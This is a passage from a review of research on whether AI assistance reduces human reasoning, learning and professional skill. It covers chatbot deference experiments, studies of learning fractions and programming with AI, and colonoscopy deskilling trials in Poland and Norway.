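The best-known result is that people followed the chatbot's wrong advice 80% of the time. Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reports this figure without saying that it covers only the questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot. They consulted it on 53% of the questions where it was wrong, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of those questions.

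Some of those people would have got the question wrong without the chatbot, because its wrong answer was the one people are already tempted to give. Participants without the chatbot missed 54% of the questions. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore a better measure of the harm than the 80% figure, though it is still substantial. When the chatbot was right, following it helped people a great deal, so Shaw and Nave do not regard deferring to an AI as irrational in itself.

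People were more careful when they had rewards and feedback. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people without rewards or feedback. But their accuracy was still only 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a question they had to answer without it.

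These experiments give the surveys some support by showing that an AI's wrong answers can lead people to do worse than they would have done alone, and that people who say they trust AI are more likely to follow its mistakes. They also make the reverse explanation more plausible, that people who are less inclined to think hard use AI more. In the first experiment, people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking used the chatbot less. A few minutes with a chatbot probably didn't create that preference, so it may partly explain why some people use AI more than others.

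The experiments don't show whether using AI causes a lasting loss of ability. Shaw and Nave describe them as a snapshot, with one kind of reasoning task and no later test. In the second and third experiments, everyone had to answer one question without the chatbot. Among people with no time limit or reward, 47% in the second experiment and 42% in the third got it right, similar to the 46% success rate of people in the first experiment who never had a chatbot. This gives no sign of an immediate loss of ability, but it is a weak test because the question came at a random point, so some people answered it before they had used the chatbot at all.

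## Learning and professional skill after the AI is taken away

Several research teams have let people use AI and then tested them without it. Most of these people were practising or learning something new, so the results mainly concern whether using AI made them learn less. There is much less evidence on deskilling, the loss of skills people already have.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited 1,222 American adults online for three randomised experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, one group with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 every problem and solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right answer. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried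 three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers did not reduce their pay.

The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements, and the third used reading questions from the SAT. In the table, *d* is the gap in correct answers divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Test without AI | People analysed | Correct: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control | *d* |
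|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 |

The first result is probably exaggerated. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. In the repeat, they screened people with a short test before anyone had AI, lost similar shares of both groups, and found an effect less than half as large.

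The AI group may have done worse because losing a tool in the middle of a task is disruptive. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this in the second and third experiments by also giving the control group a sidebar, with either worked solutions they had already seen or general test-taking tips, and removing it at the same moment. The change of screen is therefore an unlikely explanation. But losing a page of tips is much less disruptive than losing an assistant that has been doing the work. The control group had also just practised solving the same kind of problem, while many AI users had not. A few warm-up problems or a day's delay before the test would have helped to separate these effects from the effect of having learned less. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they don't know whether the harm lasts for hours or days.

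The AI group also skipped problems more often, although in the repeated fractions experiment the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Even if the AI users had solved every extra problem they skipped, the accuracy gap would have shrunk by only about half in each experiment. The rest of the gap came from wrong answers, which could reflect carelessness as well as weaker skill.

After the repeated experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used the AI. These groups got 65%, 76% and 89% of the test problems right, compared with 77% for the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these differences don't show that asking for hints is safe or that asking for answers is harmful. Those who didn't use the AI scored 12 points higher than the control group, though neither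 group had any help from it. People who turn down help may just be more motivated or better at fractions. The groups had similar scores before the experiment, but they were tested on only three easy problems.

### Learning to program with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) examined a situation closer to learning on the job. The study came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It involved 52 software engineers who programmed in Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could ask a GPT-4o assistant for help, including the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

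Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The true gap may be slightly smaller, because the paper gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, and Anthropic's chart shows the group without AI at about 65%. The effect is still fairly large (*d* = 0.74). The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

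The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors. Engineers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them what to look for.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
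| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

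Half of these people learned about as much as the engineers without AI, and the other half learned far less. The engineers who asked only about concepts also lost no time. But the groups are very small, and engineers who ask about concepts might have learned more anyway. Anthropic says the analysis does not show that the style of use caused the difference in scores.

The main comparison is a good test of forgone learning, because no participant knew Trio beforehand and the researchers assigned the AI at random. However, participants were tested minutes after a rushed task, with no follow-up. Anthropic expects larger losses from coding agents, which do more of the work unprompted. A study by Balepur and colleagues, as summarised by Oertel and colleagues, gives some support for this expectation. Students who built a website with an agent knew substantially less about their own code than students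 who used a chatbot.

Participants can cheat in all such experiments. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 25–35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin changed recruitment platforms and checked the screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked their participants not to use outside help, and cheating could have biased their results for or against AI.

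In the code-comprehension experiment by Oertel and colleagues, using an LLM cut average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15, and the later search for planted errors took only 30 seconds longer. Although participants knew this code less well than their own, they found 80% of the errors in it, compared with 67% in code they had never seen. They therefore learned quite a lot about the AI's code by prompting for it and checking it. Any cognitive debt was small, at least for a single short method.

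### Longer lessons and contrary results

Bastani and colleagues ran a much larger trial, reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023. Students practised with their notes and textbook alone, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a GPT-4 tutor designed to protect learning. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. In an exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutor's safeguards largely removed this harm, but students who had used it had no comparably large advantage in the exam.

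The harm may sometimes last. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online magazine, describes another study by Hamsa Bastani, in which students training at a game could ask an AI for help whenever they wanted. They learned less, and the gap remained weeks after the training ended. Some said they had known the help was bad for their learning but asked for it anyway when a position was difficult.

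But AI does not always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes, in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), found that access to AI while learning raised scores on a later test taken without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which reviews their experiment and several others, reports a gain of 0.27 standard deviations among 211 people. One learning session without AI raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, so access to AI increased learning by about a quarter. Most of the extra gain remained a week later.

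Some of the AI users broke the rules during the first test, and when Contractor and Reyes excluded those who admitted it, the gain fell to 0.15. The remaining gain seems to have come mainly from people who asked the AI to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had the AI. Liu and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern, but in all three studies people chose how to use the AI, which weakens the evidence. The Turkish trial is stronger evidence because the researchers decided which students got which kind of help.

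### Experienced doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It ran on randomly assigned days, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

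| | Patients | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This fits the definition of deskilling, and the detection rate matters to patients. But the study had no comparison group of clinics that never adopted AI, so some other change that winter may have caused the drop.

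The detection rate on AI days is a reason to suspect this. Even with the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. If it wasn't, either the doctors' own detection had declined too much for the AI to make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

The clinics performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, which was about as long. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

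The mix of patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma than before. However, they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

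Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate fell by 8 and 12 points at the two clinics where it started highest, but by only about 1 and 4 points at the other two.

Even if the fall was real, the doctors may not have lost an ability. They had been practising for nearly 28 years on average, so three months with AI are unlikely to have made them forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. Inattention and lost skill are both bad for patients, but inattention may be quicker to reverse. Budzyń and two co-authors called their study "hypothesis-generating" in a reply printed with van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues' letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*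 (2025).

### Evidence against lasting deskilling

A later trial in Norway found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

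The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. The Norwegian measure also leaves out small polyps, which are probably the easiest to miss. And the less experienced doctors took almost two years to complete the trial, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm.

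Outside medicine, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) is a case study of an IT services firm that stopped using software for fixed-asset accounting, the records of long-lived property such as equipment. The accountants' loss of skill became obvious only after the software was gone, though a single case study can't show how much they had known before.

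The clearest contrary evidence from an office job comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied call-centre workers with an AI assistant, which increased the number of issues they resolved by 15% on average, as Shen and Tamkin report. The workers still showed gains when the assistant was unavailable, probably because reading suggested replies all day had taught them what a good reply looks like. Many of them had plenty to learn, so the study is stronger evidence that AI can teach than that experts are safe from deskilling. In another study Shen and Tamkin cite, however, consultants without technical training did data science with AI but lost the extra ability as soon as they lost the tool.

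### Does losing a skill matter?

Some lost skills are not worth worrying about, because a tool does the job better and people can spend the time on something else, as they did when calculators replaced long division. Van de Sande and colleagues defend a version of this view for colonoscopy. They call the change "skill reallocation" because a doctor who spends less effort on spotting polyps can take more care to expose the whole bowel wall and decide what to do about each growth. On this view, a lower detection rate without AI is no more worrying than slower mental arithmetic.

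The argument works only if the person and the tool together do at least as well as the person did before. That may not have been true in the Polish study, where the detection rate was lower even on AI days. The argument also applies better to experts than to beginners. Liu and colleagues point out that someone who relies on a machine to do fractions may never be able to learn algebra, which depends on them.

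People also have to notice when the tool is wrong. In a letter printed alongside van de Sande and colleagues' own, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that doctors who wait for the AI's markings may miss growths that it does not mark. The problem is sharper for programmers, because Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind in debugging, the skill people need to check an AI's code. This argument becomes somewhat weaker as AI gets better at finding its own mistakes, because a human check is worth doing only where the human still catches something that the machine misses.

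Even an excellent tool can become unavailable, as the accountants found when their managers dropped the software. People must then take over work they no longer practise, as Bainbridge described. How much this matters depends on the job. An accountant can usually look up a forgotten procedure, but a doctor has to recognise a growth on sight during an examination.

Van de Sande and colleagues accept that reallocation becomes unsafe if hospitals do not preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or misleading. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. They do not say how much practice would be enough.
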